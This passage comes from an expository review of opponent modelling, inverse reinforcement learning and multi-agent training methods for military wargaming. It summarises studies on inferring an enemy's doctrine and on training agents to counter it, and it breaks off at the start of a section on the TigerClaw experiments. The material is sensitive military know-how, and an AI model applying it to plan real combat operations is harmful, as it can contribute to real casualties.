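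What an opponent model should predict depends on the task, according to *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026), a study partly funded by the Army Research Laboratory. The study compared existing methods in a simplified poker game, a predator-prey chase, a food-gathering game and a football simulation. A method that predicts the opponent's current view and next action did well at poker, where a hand lasts two or three steps, but struggled in the chase. A method that predicts future states did well at gathering food when everything was visible. In one version of the chase, where the agent saw only part of the field, that second method did worse than using no opponent model.

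Their own system learns four summaries, which predict the opponent's actions, the opponent's observations, future states and the agent's own future rewards. It also learns how much weight to give each summary. The system matched or beat the other methods in most of the tests. A simple classifier could also identify the opponent from the summary with accuracy well above chance, so the summary captures something about how an opponent plays.

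These lists of numbers are a poor substitute for a description of doctrine, though, because an officer can't read "strikes the attacker at obstacles" from them. Training also required the opponents' own actions and observations, which Blue can record in a simulator but not from a real enemy. Every method did worse against opponents that were absent from training.

### When does an opponent model help?

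Researchers usually report whether a new opponent model beats a baseline, but much less often when or why it does. Petran and Edelkamp (2027) examine this in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, using a game in which two agents race to collect food on an 11-by-11 grid. The agents can't see through walls, and they can see only two squares away in thick fog or five in thin fog. One map has five pieces of food close together in the centre, and the other has seven scattered behind walls. Each piece is worth one point, and the maps are symmetrical, so an agent's fair share is half the food.

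The opponent model is a neural network that takes the agent's recent observations and produces a heatmap of where the opponent is probably heading. After each game, the food that the opponent reached becomes the training label for the steps leading up to it. The baseline agent has the same decision network without the heatmap. Both agents trained for 30,000 games against a "greedy" opponent that goes for the nearest food and gives up on it if the agent is closer. Petran and Edelkamp repeated each training run three times and tested each trained agent in 1,000 games per opponent.

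They also tested the agents against two opponents they had not trained with. One picks a piece of food at random and sticks with it. The other, a tracker, sees through the fog and tries to take whatever food is nearest the agent. The table shows how many more points per game the agent scored with the opponent model than without it. The figures are for the map with scattered food and the more reliable of two training settings.

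| Opponent | Thick fog | Thin fog |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy (used in training) | +0.64 ± 0.20 | +0.41 ± 0.07 |
| Random choice of food | +0.31 ± 0.31 | +0.52 ± 0.10 |
| Tracker | +0.12 ± 0.39 | +0.02 ± 0.09 |

Against the greedy opponent, the agent with the model collected 95% of its fair share in thick fog and 99.9% in thin fog, compared with 77–88% for the baseline. Against the tracker, the advantage almost disappeared. Petran and Edelkamp explain that a food-seeker's movements reveal where it wants to go, which the agent didn't already know. The tracker follows the agent, which already knows its own position. On the map with clustered food, both agents got about their full share when training went well, because an agent that lost one piece could easily reach another.

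They then blanked out the heatmap in trained agents to see how much the agents relied on it. In thick fog on the scattered map, the score against the greedy opponent fell from 3.33 to 2.23, about half a point below the baseline, so that agent was using the prediction. Under a less stable training setting, the baseline often learned badly. In that setting, in thick fog on the clustered map, the agent with the model beat the baseline by 0.57 points, and still beat it by 0.53 with the heatmap blanked out. Most of the benefit there came from steadier training, and very little from predicting the opponent's destination during the game.

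The study used only three training runs per setting, and the uncertainty for the random opponent in thick fog is as large as the gain. The heatmap draws on a history of observations that the baseline never receives, so memory alone might explain part of the advantage. Blanking the heatmap gives the agent an input unlike anything in its training, which could lower the score by itself. The opponent model had also seen the random opponent during an earlier stage of training, although the decision network had not, so the result does not test whether the system can recognise a wholly new kind of enemy.

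A real Red force would be partly like the food-seeker and partly like the tracker. It may want a particular bridge, which Blue could infer from its movements, but it would also react to Blue. The study suggests that inferring Red's destination will help most when Red has aims of its own, Blue can't see much, and losing a race to an objective would hurt Blue badly.

### Inferring the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) runs ordinary reinforcement learning backwards: an observer sees the actions and estimates what reward would make them sensible. The observer often assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features,

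$$R(s,a)=w_1\phi_1(s,a)+\dots+w_k\phi_k(s,a),$$

where each $\phi_i$ measures something the opponent might care about, such as ground gained or troops lost, and the weight $w_i$ is how much it cares. Since real opponents make mistakes, a common version assumes that better actions are only more likely:

$$P(a\mid s,R)=\frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a;R)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q^*(s,a';R)}}.$$

Here $Q^*(s,a;R)$ is the return from taking action $a$ and acting optimally afterwards, and a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. With a starting probability for each possible reward, the Bayesian calculation is the same as before, but it covers every combination of weights instead of a list of doctrines.

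Inferring a reward is attractive for military use because the reward might carry over to new terrain. Red's tactics at the river depend on the ridge, so Blue can't use a tally of Red's past actions to calculate what Red would do on a different battlefield. If Blue knows that Red values hitting vehicles from the side and keeping its anti-tank team alive, it can put that reward into a simulation of the new battlefield and calculate what Red would do there.

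In *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Shinde and Doshi (2025) applied IRL to real attackers in computer security. They reconstructed the attackers' actions from the logs of compromised computers and estimated how much weight the attackers gave to six things, including causing damage, staying in the system and erasing evidence. They report that an attacker's preferences tend to stay the same when its tools change, which is roughly the stability Blue would hope for in doctrine. Nobody knew the attackers' true preferences, so Shinde and Doshi checked whether two IRL methods agreed. Agreement is some reassurance, but both methods can make the same mistake if they start from the same six features.

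Speed is another obstacle, because a commander may need an answer before the battle is over. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ghanem, Howell and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier IRL methods based on neural networks typically needed large batches of complete recordings. The paper's own method updates its estimate after every observed action, and it outperformed several leading alternatives on standard simulated tasks.

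### The 36 firefights

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Strategy Identification* (Rucker, Adams and colleagues, 2021), funded by the US Office of Naval Research, gave an early demonstration in simulated ground combat. The researchers ran 36 firefights in a combat game, with 12 soldiers on the Red side and 11 on the Blue. The game's own AI moved each soldier, and the researchers nudged each side towards an overall strategy. Red always assaulted. Blue, the side whose strategy the method had to identify, assaulted in 12 firefights, flanked in 13 and fell back in 11. The researchers recorded each soldier's position and health every three seconds.

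They then built a much simpler simulation from the recordings. A learning agent replaced one Blue soldier and, at each step, either stayed put or moved in one of eight directions. Everyone else repeated their recorded movements, whatever the agent did.

The method compared situations using a kernel, a function $k(s,s')$ that is close to 1 when two situations are similar and close to 0 when they are not. The kernel was based on the soldier's distances to the nearest and farthest living Red and Blue soldiers, and on the angles between the two sides.

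1. Build a profile of Blue's recorded behaviour, $\mu_E$, by adding up the kernel over all $N$ recorded situations and scaling the result: $\mu_E\approx\frac{T}{N}\sum_s k(s,\cdot)$, with $T=20$. The profile is high for situations similar to those in which Blue spent a lot of time.
2. Choose a random reward, train a policy to maximise it, and calculate that policy's profile, $\bar\mu_1$.
3. Create a new reward from the difference between the two profiles: $R_i(s)=\langle\mu_E-\bar\mu_{i-1},k(s,\cdot)\rangle$. It favours situations that Blue was in more often than the policies trained so far.
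4. Train a policy on the new reward and calculate its profile, $\mu_i$.
5. Mix this into the running profile, $\bar\mu_i=\bar\mu_{i-1}+\beta_i(\mu_i-\bar\mu_{i-1})$, choosing the $\beta_i$ that brings the mixture closest to $\mu_E$.
6. Repeat from step 3 until the mixture is close enough to $\mu_E$. Then keep the single reward whose own policy came closest to Blue's recorded behaviour.

This produced one reward for each match. The researchers trained a classifier on 35 of the matches, used it to predict Blue's strategy in the remaining one, and repeated this until every match had been the test case. The classifier was right 72% of the time with the inferred rewards and 61% with the behaviour profiles from step 1. Always answering "flank" would have been right 36% of the time.

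So both kinds of data contained information about strategy. The rewards seemed to contain more, but the difference between 72% and 61% is only four matches (26 correct versus 22), which could easily be luck.

Assault and fallback were the easiest to tell apart, while the classifier often confused flanking with assault. The researchers also grouped the rewards without giving the software the strategy labels. One group held 82% of the fallback matches and another held 80% of the flanks and assaults. The seven remaining matches were a mixture of all three strategies, and were exactly the ones in which the two sides had started very close together. Soldiers often died quickly in those matches, and the game's AI had little time to carry out its assigned strategy. Four of the classifier's mistakes, all confusions between flanking and fallback, were in this group. A better algorithm might not have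 helped much with these matches, because Blue's strategy had barely affected what happened.

The conditions were also unusually favourable. There were only three strategies, all scripted by the researchers, and the classifier had labelled examples of each and received everyone's exact position. All the fighting took place on flat, open ground 340 metres across. Rucker and colleagues argue that a reward should remain useful when the setting changes, but matches on open ground alone could not test this.

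*AeroIntent* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, harder test of that sort with simulated drones. A drone near a guarded building had one of five intentions: passing through, observing, probing the defences, attacking or escaping. The researchers wrote 22 flight programs, each carrying out one of these intentions in a different way, and tested their system only on programs it had not encountered before. Using radar tracks, a camera image and a small language model, the system identified the intention correctly 71.56% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. So some of what a system learns about intent carries over to unfamiliar tactics. But it was still wrong more than a quarter of the time, even with a single drone and a known target location.

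### Why several rewards fit the same actions

In IRL, many rewards can explain the same behaviour, and more data cannot fully remove this difficulty. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons for it. A reward that is the same for every action makes all behaviour optimal, so it fits anything observed. Doubling every reward changes no decision. Finally, two quite different aims may lead to the same actions in the situations observed.

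The last of these matters most in combat. Suppose Red's anti-tank team fires one missile from the ridge, destroys a vehicle and withdraws. If it had stayed, it would have fired four missiles and destroyed two vehicles, but Blue's artillery would have had a 60% chance of destroying the team, compared with 10% if it left at once. Here are two possible explanations:

- Red wants to protect the team. A destroyed vehicle is worth 1 point and losing the team costs 4. Withdrawing is worth 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and staying is worth 2 − 2.4 = −0.4.
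- Red is short of missiles. A destroyed vehicle is worth 1 point and each missile costs 0.6. Withdrawing is worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and staying is worth 2 − 2.4 = −0.4.

Both explanations predict that the team will withdraw, so Blue could watch this happen a hundred times without learning which is right. If Blue's artillery has moved away and the risk to the team is only 10% even if it stays, a Red force that wants to protect the team will keep firing, since staying is now worth 1.6, while one that is short of missiles will still leave. Blue's plan might depend on whether the team stays or leaves.

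*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) states the general result that behaviour in one task always fits infinitely many rewards. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyses which rewards remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data. It adds that this ambiguity is often harmless because the remaining candidates may all lead to the same decision. If Blue only ever meets Red at this ridge with its artillery in place, Blue doesn't need to know why Red withdraws.

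Watching Red under different conditions can narrow down the rewards that might explain its actions. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that, in one class of problems, an observer can recover the reward shared by two agents, up to a constant, if the agents face suitably different dynamics or discount the future differently. But the observer has to know that both agents are pursuing the same reward, and two Red units on different parts of the front may have different missions.

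All of this assumes that Red has a consistent aim, which can be checked. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025), whose main example is an enemy's adaptive radar, covers statistical tests of whether noisy behaviour is consistent with maximising any utility.

### Doctrine, terrain, orders or chance?

Even a correct estimate of what Red wanted in one battle may be weak evidence of its doctrine. Red's team may have left the ridge because its doctrine is to strike and withdraw, because the only good cover was behind the ridge, because a commander ordered it back, or because its radio broke.

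Repeated battles on the same ground separate these explanations slowly. Suppose that a team taught to strike and withdraw would leave the ridge 90% of the time, while a team with no such training would leave 70% of the time because of the terrain. Each withdrawal favours the doctrine explanation by only 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3 to 1. Three withdrawals in a row would shift the odds by a factor of about 2, and it would take 12 to shift them by a factor of about 20.

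On flat ground, where an untrained team might withdraw only 20% of the time, each withdrawal favours doctrine as the explanation by 4.5 to 1, and two withdrawals favour it by more than 20 to 1. Blue therefore learns more from a few battles in different places than from many in the same one. In a real war, though, Blue can't choose where Red fights, and early on it may have only a handful of engagements to learn from. If the same Red commander gave the orders in all of them, they may not be independent either.

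The calculation also assumes that Red's doctrine stays the same. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, point out that when all the agents are learning, the record of past interactions mixes policies that the opponent has since abandoned. The agents are also modelling one another, so Blue has to consider what Red expects Blue to do, and Red may even make some moves only because Blue is watching. Blue can keep up with a changing enemy by giving old battles less weight, as the agent with fading counts did. But with that agent's settings, Blue would be judging Red on about five observations, which in the example above is too few to tell whether Red is following a doctrine or just using a convenient ridge.

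## How do agents learn to beat a particular opponent?

Once Blue has a Red policy to fight in a simulator, whether a programmer scripted it or an analyst inferred it, Blue's agents learn to counter it mostly through repetition. They fight it thousands or millions of times, and after each batch of battles the training software makes the actions that worked more likely. What the agents learn depends heavily on which opponents they meet and which outcomes earn reward.

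### The training loop

1. Choose Red's policy for the next battles, either a fixed one or a random draw from a collection.
2. Run many battles in parallel. Record what every Blue unit observed and did, and what reward the team received.
3. Estimate how much each unit's actions contributed to the result.
4. Adjust Blue's policies slightly, so that actions with better results than expected become more likely.
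5. Repeat with new battles.

If Red's policy is fixed, any reinforcement learning algorithm can search for a best response to it, as Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, point out. Let $\theta$ stand for the adjustable numbers in Blue's neural networks, and $\sigma_R$ for the probability of drawing each Red policy in step 1. Blue's objective is

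$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_R\sim\sigma_R}\big[U_B(\pi_\theta,\pi_R)\big],$$

its expected return averaged over the Red policies it might meet. If $\sigma_R$ puts all its weight on one policy, the maximum is a best response to that policy.

Policy-gradient methods climb this function in small steps. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, gives the direction of the step for agent $i$ as

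$$\nabla_{\theta_i}J=\mathbb{E}\big[Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i(a_i\mid h_i)\big].$$

Here $h_i$ is agent $i$'s history of observations and actions, $\mathbf{h}$ and $\mathbf{a}$ are the histories and actions of the whole team, and $Q$ is the team's expected return from that point. The gradient of the logarithm is the change to the network that would make action $a_i$ more likely, and $Q$ scales that change.

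If every return is positive, this formula pushes up the probability of good and bad actions alike, though by different amounts. Practical methods therefore take the return that follows an action and subtract $V(\mathbf{h})$, the average return from that position. The difference is the action's "advantage". Suppose Blue wins 55% of battles from a certain position, 80% if its tanks take the ford and 30% if they rush the bridge. Taking the ford then gets a push of +0.25, and rushing the bridge gets a push of −0.25.

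Red's policy affects the gradient only through the recorded battles, so the agents can learn to counter Red without any description of its doctrine. They will also learn to exploit any mistake that the simulated Red makes and the real one doesn't.

### Sharing credit among teammates

Step 3 is difficult because teammates usually share one reward. Suppose the tanks cross at the ford while the infantry fires at the bridge, and the team can now expect 10 points. Both groups get the same signal, even if the infantry was shooting at an empty trench. Turning a shared reward into a useful signal for each agent is called credit assignment, which *LangMARL* (2026) describes as a central challenge for cooperative teams.

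A 2018 method called COMA asks how the team would have done if one agent had acted differently and the others had not:

$$A_i(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})=Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})-\sum_{a_i'}\pi_i(a_i'\mid h_i)\,Q(\mathbf{h},a_i',\mathbf{a}_{-i}).$$

Say the team could have expected 4 points if the tanks had waited, and 9 if the infantry had rested. If each was equally likely to choose either of its two actions, the average expected scores are 7 for the tanks' choices and 9.5 for the infantry's. The tanks therefore get 10 − 7 = 3 points of credit, and the infantry gets 10 − 9.5 = 0.5.

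No single unit could estimate $Q$ for the whole team from its own position, but a simulator has every unit's history, so the training software can use information that the agents will lack in battle. After training, each agent acts on its own observations, so the team can keep fighting if the enemy jams its radios. This arrangement is called centralised training with decentralised execution.

The extra information can make a large difference. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes how DeepMind trained AlphaStar in 2019. During training only, the network that estimated the chance of winning also received the opponent's observations. In a test against fixed opponents, agents trained this way won 82% of games on average, compared with 22% for agents trained without those observations. Amato cautions that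 in this kind of method, replacing the agents' histories with the true state, instead of adding it to them, can bias what they learn.

*QMIX* (2018) is a well-known value-based method, meaning that its agents learn how good each action is and take the best one. Each agent has its own estimate, $Q_i(h_i,a_i)$, and a "mixing" network combines them into an estimate for the team:

$$Q_{\text{tot}}=f(Q_1,\dots,Q_n),\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial Q_i}\ge 0.$$

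Because of the second condition, raising one agent's value never lowers the team's, so when each agent picks its own best action, those picks together form the best joint action under $Q_{\text{tot}}$. Ten units with twelve actions each compare 120 values instead of 62 billion combinations.

QMIX's condition prevents it from representing some kinds of teamwork. Suppose two tanks would succeed if they crossed together, but one crossing alone would be destroyed. Each tank should cross if the other does and wait if the other waits. Under the condition, a tank's ranking of its own actions can't depend on what the other tank does at the same moment, so the estimate must be wrong in at least one of the two cases.

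MAPPO is an actor-critic method: each agent has a policy (the actor), and a shared network (the critic) estimates the team's return during training. It limits the size of each update by maximising

$$\min\big(r_iA,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_i,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A\big),\qquad r_i=\frac{\pi_i^{\text{new}}(a_i\mid h_i)}{\pi_i^{\text{old}}(a_i\mid h_i)}.$$

With $\epsilon=0.2$, if an action had a 10% probability and turned out well, training stops raising its probability once it reaches 12%, until the agents have fought new battles. This keeps a few lucky results from ruining a policy. MAPPO gives every agent the same team advantage $A$, so it does less than COMA to separate their contributions, but Amato reports that newer methods tend to outperform COMA, and MAPPO is very popular.

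### Using an opponent model

The basic loop produces one policy for one Red force, or a compromise policy for a mixture of Red forces. With an opponent model, Blue can adapt its behaviour to the Red force it seems to be facing.

The model's output can be an extra input to the policy. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) does this for poker. Its network condenses each finished hand into a summary, then combines the summaries into a description of the opponent's play. The agent trained against strong players, old copies of itself and hand-written players with typical human flaws, such as betting too aggressively. In Leduc hold'em, a simplified form of poker, it won about 1.0 big blind (the standard stake) per hand from the flawed players, twice as much as an agent trained only against strong ones. It also did well against flawed players it had not met in training. But the hand-written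 players never changed their habits, and a poker session can last thousands of hands, whereas the first week of a war would give Blue far less evidence.

Alternatively, Blue can prepare several counters and choose among them during the battle. In *Bayesian Policy Reuse* (2015), an agent trains a library of policies in advance and picks one using signals that correlate with how well each performs. *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (2026) considers two ways to choose. A classifier can identify the opponent first, or a second learning agent can learn from the rewards alone which counter to use.

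*Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues, 2026), a Dutch study with one co-author from a military faculty, shows how easy it is to give a selector too much credit. Its selector, built for the small strategy game MicroRTS, scouts the enemy's buildings and units, estimates which training opponents the enemy resembles, and picks a set of commands, such as "build heavy units", for a single policy to carry out. Compared with an ordinary agent given the same amount of training, the system raised the win rate from 1% to 34% against the strongest opponent and from 55% to 97% against another. Neither opponent had appeared in training.

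Leenders and colleagues conclude that the gain came from training the policy to follow commands, not from adapting to the opponent. The selector issued much the same commands against nearly every opponent. Even choosing the best fixed commands for each opponent with hindsight would have beaten the best single set by only three percentage points. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because they trained each system once and tested it on one map.

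Blue can also use the model as a simulated enemy, trying out moves against it before acting. In *Model-Based Opponent Modeling* (2021), the agent also simulates how its opponent might be learning, because a model fitted to past behaviour lags behind an opponent that keeps changing. Looking far ahead is difficult because the number of possible sequences grows quickly and errors in the simulation build up with every step. With twelve possible actions, there are 1,728 sequences of three actions and about three million of six. A language model can also play the enemy, as in the negotiation games of *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026), where it imitates the other party based on the record of earlier rounds.

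These approaches can overlap. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026), a system for defending computer networks, feeds a learned summary of the attacker into its policy and recalculates that summary as it plays out imagined attacks.

### Which opponents to train against

A fixed script requires the fewest resources of any opponent, and is a natural choice if Blue is confident about Red's doctrine. Fixed scripts are also common in research. *StarCraft+* (2025) criticises the most widely used benchmark for team learning because the enemy is always the game's built-in AI, and proposes having learned policies fight each other instead.

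Agents learn little from a weak opponent. Hill (2025), in *Co-Evolving Complexity*, trained a team of four defenders and an attacker that designs enemy units and chooses where they appear. After 500 battles against each other, the attacker threatened both flanks in 94% of battles and sheltered damaging units behind tough ones in 98%. An attacker trained against defenders that acted at random used these tactics in only 14% and 21% of battles. Part of the gap arose because those battles averaged 14 steps instead of 83, which left less time for the tactics to appear. But the attacker also won so easily that training gave it no incentive to develop cleverer tactics.

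*Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common version of self-play in which one side's policy stays frozen while the other adapts, and then the sides swap roles. Each side can become so specialised in beating the other's latest policy that it can no longer beat earlier ones.

Keeping a population of old policies as opponents reduces the forgetting. In "fictitious" self-play, the agent meets all of them equally often, which wastes time on opponents it always beats. AlphaStar's designers introduced a "prioritised" version. If agent $A$ beats stored policy $B$ with probability $x_B$, it meets $B$ with a probability proportional to

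$$f(x_B)=(1-x_B)^p.$$

Suppose Blue beats three stored Red policies in 95%, 60% and 20% of battles. With $p=1$, it spends 4% of its training on the first, 32% on the second and 64% on the third.

Vinyals and colleagues compared these options in a scaled-down version of their set-up. Elo measures overall strength, and the last column gives the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

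| Training opponents | Elo | Worst win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only (self-play) | 1519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1143 | 69% |
| Past versions, harder ones more often | 1273 | 70% |
| Half latest version, half prioritised past versions | 1540 | 71% |

Agents trained through self-play became strong but forgot some of what they had learned. Training only against past versions of themselves prevented the forgetting but left them much weaker. An equal mix of the two methods avoided both problems.

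### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot and colleagues proposed a more systematic way to build a population. Their algorithm, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), alternates between training new policies and working out how to mix the existing ones:

1. Start each side with one policy, which acts at random.
2. Simulate battles between every Blue policy and every Red policy, and put the average results in a table.
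3. Treat the table as a small game and calculate a mixture of policies for each side, for example a Nash equilibrium.
4. Train a new Blue policy against Red's mixture, and a new Red policy against Blue's.
5. Add the new policies to the table and return to step 2.

Suppose that after a few rounds of the river battle each side has two useful policies, and Blue's chances of winning are as follows.

| | Red guards the bridge | Red guards the ford |
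|---|---|---|
| Blue rushes the bridge | 30% | 90% |
| Blue takes the ford | 80% | 20% |

In equilibrium, Blue picks each route half the time, Red guards the bridge 58% of the time, and Blue wins 55% of battles. Blue then trains a new policy against that Red mixture. This policy might use a feint at the bridge that draws the anti-tank team away from the ford and wins 70% of the time. The feint becomes a third row, Red trains against the new Blue mixture, and the process continues until neither side finds an improvement. If the training in step 4 always found a true best response, the final mixtures would be an equilibrium of the whole game. In practice, training may miss a best response, so the process can stop too early.

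The weighting in step 3 determines what kind of counter the agent learns. Putting all the weight on the enemy's newest policy gives a form of self-play, and weighting all policies equally gives fictitious play. Putting all the weight on the Red policy that Blue expects to meet gives a counter tailored to that policy. Lanctot and colleagues gave every policy a minimum probability, because an agent trained only against an equilibrium mixture gets no practice in situations that the mixture never reaches.

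PSRO takes a lot of computation because each new policy may have to relearn basic skills and the table has $K^n$ entries for $n$ players with $K$ policies each. Several successors aim to reduce the simulation needed, including *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) and *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026). In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), a language model writes each new policy as a computer program. This could be useful to a military staff because people can read the program to see what the tactic is.

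### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar's training in 2019 is the best-known use of a league, a population in which some agents exist only to find weaknesses in the others. It had twelve learning agents:

- Three main agents, one for each of the game's playable races, had to beat everyone. About a third of their games were self-play, half were against past players with the harder ones more often, and the rest were mainly against exploiters and old opponents they could no longer beat.
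- Three main exploiters trained against the main agents alone. Once an exploiter beat all three in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the system stored a copy of it as a new opponent and reset it to its starting point.
- Six league exploiters looked for strategies that nobody in the whole league could beat.

The main exploiters come closest to what the Army researchers proposed, since each one only had to learn to beat particular opponents. DeepMind used them only as training opponents. In the reduced set-up, adding main exploiters raised the main agent's Elo from 1540 to 1693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1824. On the usual Elo scale, that total gain of 284 points means winning about 84% of games against the original agent.

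AlphaStar trained for 44 days on 384 of Google's specialised AI processors, producing almost 900 players. The final agents ranked above 99.8% of active human players. They played under anonymous accounts, and Vinyals and colleagues noted that these games did not directly measure how easily someone could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

An army could buy the computing power more easily than the data. AlphaStar began by imitating people, using 971,000 recorded games, and its designers kept steering it towards human strategies throughout training. In the reduced set-up, an agent without human data reached an Elo of only 149. No army has a million recordings of a foreign brigade in combat. Without such data, the agents in a military league could spend their training perfecting counters to Red tactics that no human commander would use.

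Later leagues are often smaller. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, a 2023 successor, gave the exploiters specific goals and added opponent modelling. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner raced its own past versions 75% of the time and otherwise a racer from a fixed set of 20. Straka and Schmid's agent in *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025) reached the top 25 human players of Generals.io, a simpler strategy game with hidden information, after 36 hours of self-play on one graphics processor. It trained against a pool of only three recent versions of itself and beat a version trained without the pool in 70% of games. It also started from human play, using 16,320 recorded games.

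### What the reward pays for

The safest reward is the outcome itself. AlphaStar received 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, with no discount, although it also got extra rewards for following human strategies. But a reward that comes only at the end of a long battle makes it hard to tell which of several thousand actions mattered.

Designers therefore pay for progress along the way. Straka and Schmid did so by giving every state a "potential", $\phi(s)$, and rewarding changes in it:

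$$r_{\text{shaped}}=r_{\text{original}}+\gamma\,\phi(s')-\phi(s).$$

Their potential was higher the more land, troops and castles the agent held relative to its opponent. Over a whole game the added terms cancel, except for the first and last:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0).$$

An agent therefore can't collect points by repeatedly capturing the same hill. If the designer also sets the potential to zero when the game ends, the potential adds only a constant that depends on the starting position, so the best policies don't change.

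The added reward still changed how the agent played. Without it, the agent spent most of its time massing troops and attacking, which experienced players could fend off. With it, the agent built up an advantage before attacking, and it beat the more aggressive version in 72% of games. Training stops well short of a perfect policy, and the added reward influences which imperfect policy the agent learns.

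Rewarding kills or distance directly can change which policy is best. If damage is left out, the OpSim reward that Goecks and colleagues used gives 1 point per kill, −1 per loss and −0.01 per step for each kilometre from the objective. Suppose Blue starts the river battle two kilometres from the village. It can attack, which takes 50 steps, destroys four Red units and loses three of its own, for a score of 4 − 3 − 0.5 = 0.5. Or it can stay where it is and shell the village, destroying three Red units without loss. Over 100 steps, shelling scores 3 − 2 = 1, so Blue learns never to take the village. Over 200 steps, shelling scores 3 − 4 = −1, so Blue learns to attack. A time limit chosen to save computing time can therefore determine whether Blue attempts its mission.

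A bonus of 10 points for capturing the village would solve this in the shorter battle, but it would also make the attack worthwhile if it lost nine more vehicles. Whoever sets the bonus decides how many casualties the village is worth. The weights also stay fixed after training, while a real mission may change within hours. An earlier version of the Army laboratory's proposal, *Multi-Agent Coordination for Strategic Maneuver with a Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (Fernandez, Asher and colleagues, 2021), warns that an agent that is merely optimal could cause catastrophic losses if its mission changes unexpectedly.

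An agent can also score well because the designer measured the wrong thing. Leenders and colleagues gave each command in MicroRTS a test of success and trained their agent, aiming for a pass rate of at least 80% on each test. The "offense" and "harass" commands both reached 79%. The researchers then ran pairs of games from the same position, changing only the command, and found that neither command moved units further forward. During training, the agent had mostly received "offense" in situations where the test was easy to pass, and it often passed the "harass" test by doing what it would have done anyway. The researchers now recommend scoring a command by the difference it makes compared with another command in the same situation.

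## What have experiments in military simulations shown?

Learned agents have beaten scripted opponents in several military simulations, sometimes by wide margins. In others they lost to a simple script or failed to kill a single enemy. Some experiments used MARL, while others trained a single commander or involved no training. In all of them the researchers supplied the opponent, so the agents never had to work out how an unknown enemy fights.

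### Training Red to beat an existing Blue strategy

Ballard (2022), in *Training Intelligent Red Team Agents Via Reinforcement Deep Learning*, trained a force to beat one particular strategy and then changed the strategy. The study, at the Naval Postgraduate School for the US Marine Corps, had three stages:

1. A Blue team learned to defeat a Red team that stood still. The result served as Blue's existing strategy.
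2. Ballard froze Blue's policy and trained Red to beat it.
3. Ballard then made Blue less predictable. At each step, a Blue unit made a random move with a probability of 25% in some runs and 75% in others, and otherwise followed its old policy. The two sides fought 100 battles.

The battlefield was an empty grid, 10 or 15 hexagons across, with two or five identical company-sized units on each side. Red won only if it eliminated every Blue unit. Ballard compared three standard algorithms, including PPO, the single-agent method that MAPPO extends. This is MARL in the broad sense because several units learned to fight as a team, but the algorithms had no special method for dividing credit among teammates.

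Across 304 training runs, Red won an average of 32% of the final battles, but few runs came close to that average. Red won no final battles in 59% of the runs and almost all of them in a smaller group. Ballard says that in the runs Red never won, neither side wiped out the other. The units could not tell each other where the enemy was, and Ballard suggests that they may have spent much of their training wandering around the map.

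Ballard concludes that Red was fairly resistant to changes in Blue's strategy. Over all the runs, changing how often Blue moved at random from 25% to 75% of the time made no detectable difference. Ballard found one exception, a large drop in win rate for Red teams trained with PPO, but the statistical model behind it looks unreliable. The model estimates 46 quantities from 92 training runs, and at the midpoint of all the settings it predicts an impossible win rate of −18%. In the same 92 runs, the simple correlation between Blue's randomness and Red's win rate was 0.04, which is close to zero.

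The larger problem is that Ballard does not report how often Red beat the original, unchanged Blue. Without that figure, Red's 32% win rate could be a steep fall from, say, 90%, or no fall at all. Comparing the results at 25% and 75% randomness can't settle this, because Red's win rate may already have fallen at 25%.

Random moves are also a poor imitation of an enemy that adapts. Ballard's Blue made fewer of the moves that Red punished, but it replaced them with random ones, so it probably fought worse overall. Red could cope with this weaker Blue and still lose to one that deliberately changed its plan.

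According to Ballard, Red was much more sensitive to the simulated environment than to Blue's strategy. The number of Blue units mattered most. Judging by the figures, Red won around 60% of battles against two units and almost none against five. Because the map size and the number of units stayed the same through all three stages of each run, the result shows which battles were hard for Red to learn, but not whether a Red team trained on one map could fight on another.

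### The learned commander in TigerClaw

The Army's TigerClaw experiments compared learned commanders with a human player in one simulator and with written doctrine in another. Goecks and colleagues built the scenario in both *StarCraft II* and OpSim. The Blue force has to cross a wadi, a dry riverbed with only a few crossing points, then destroy the Red force and take ground on the far side.

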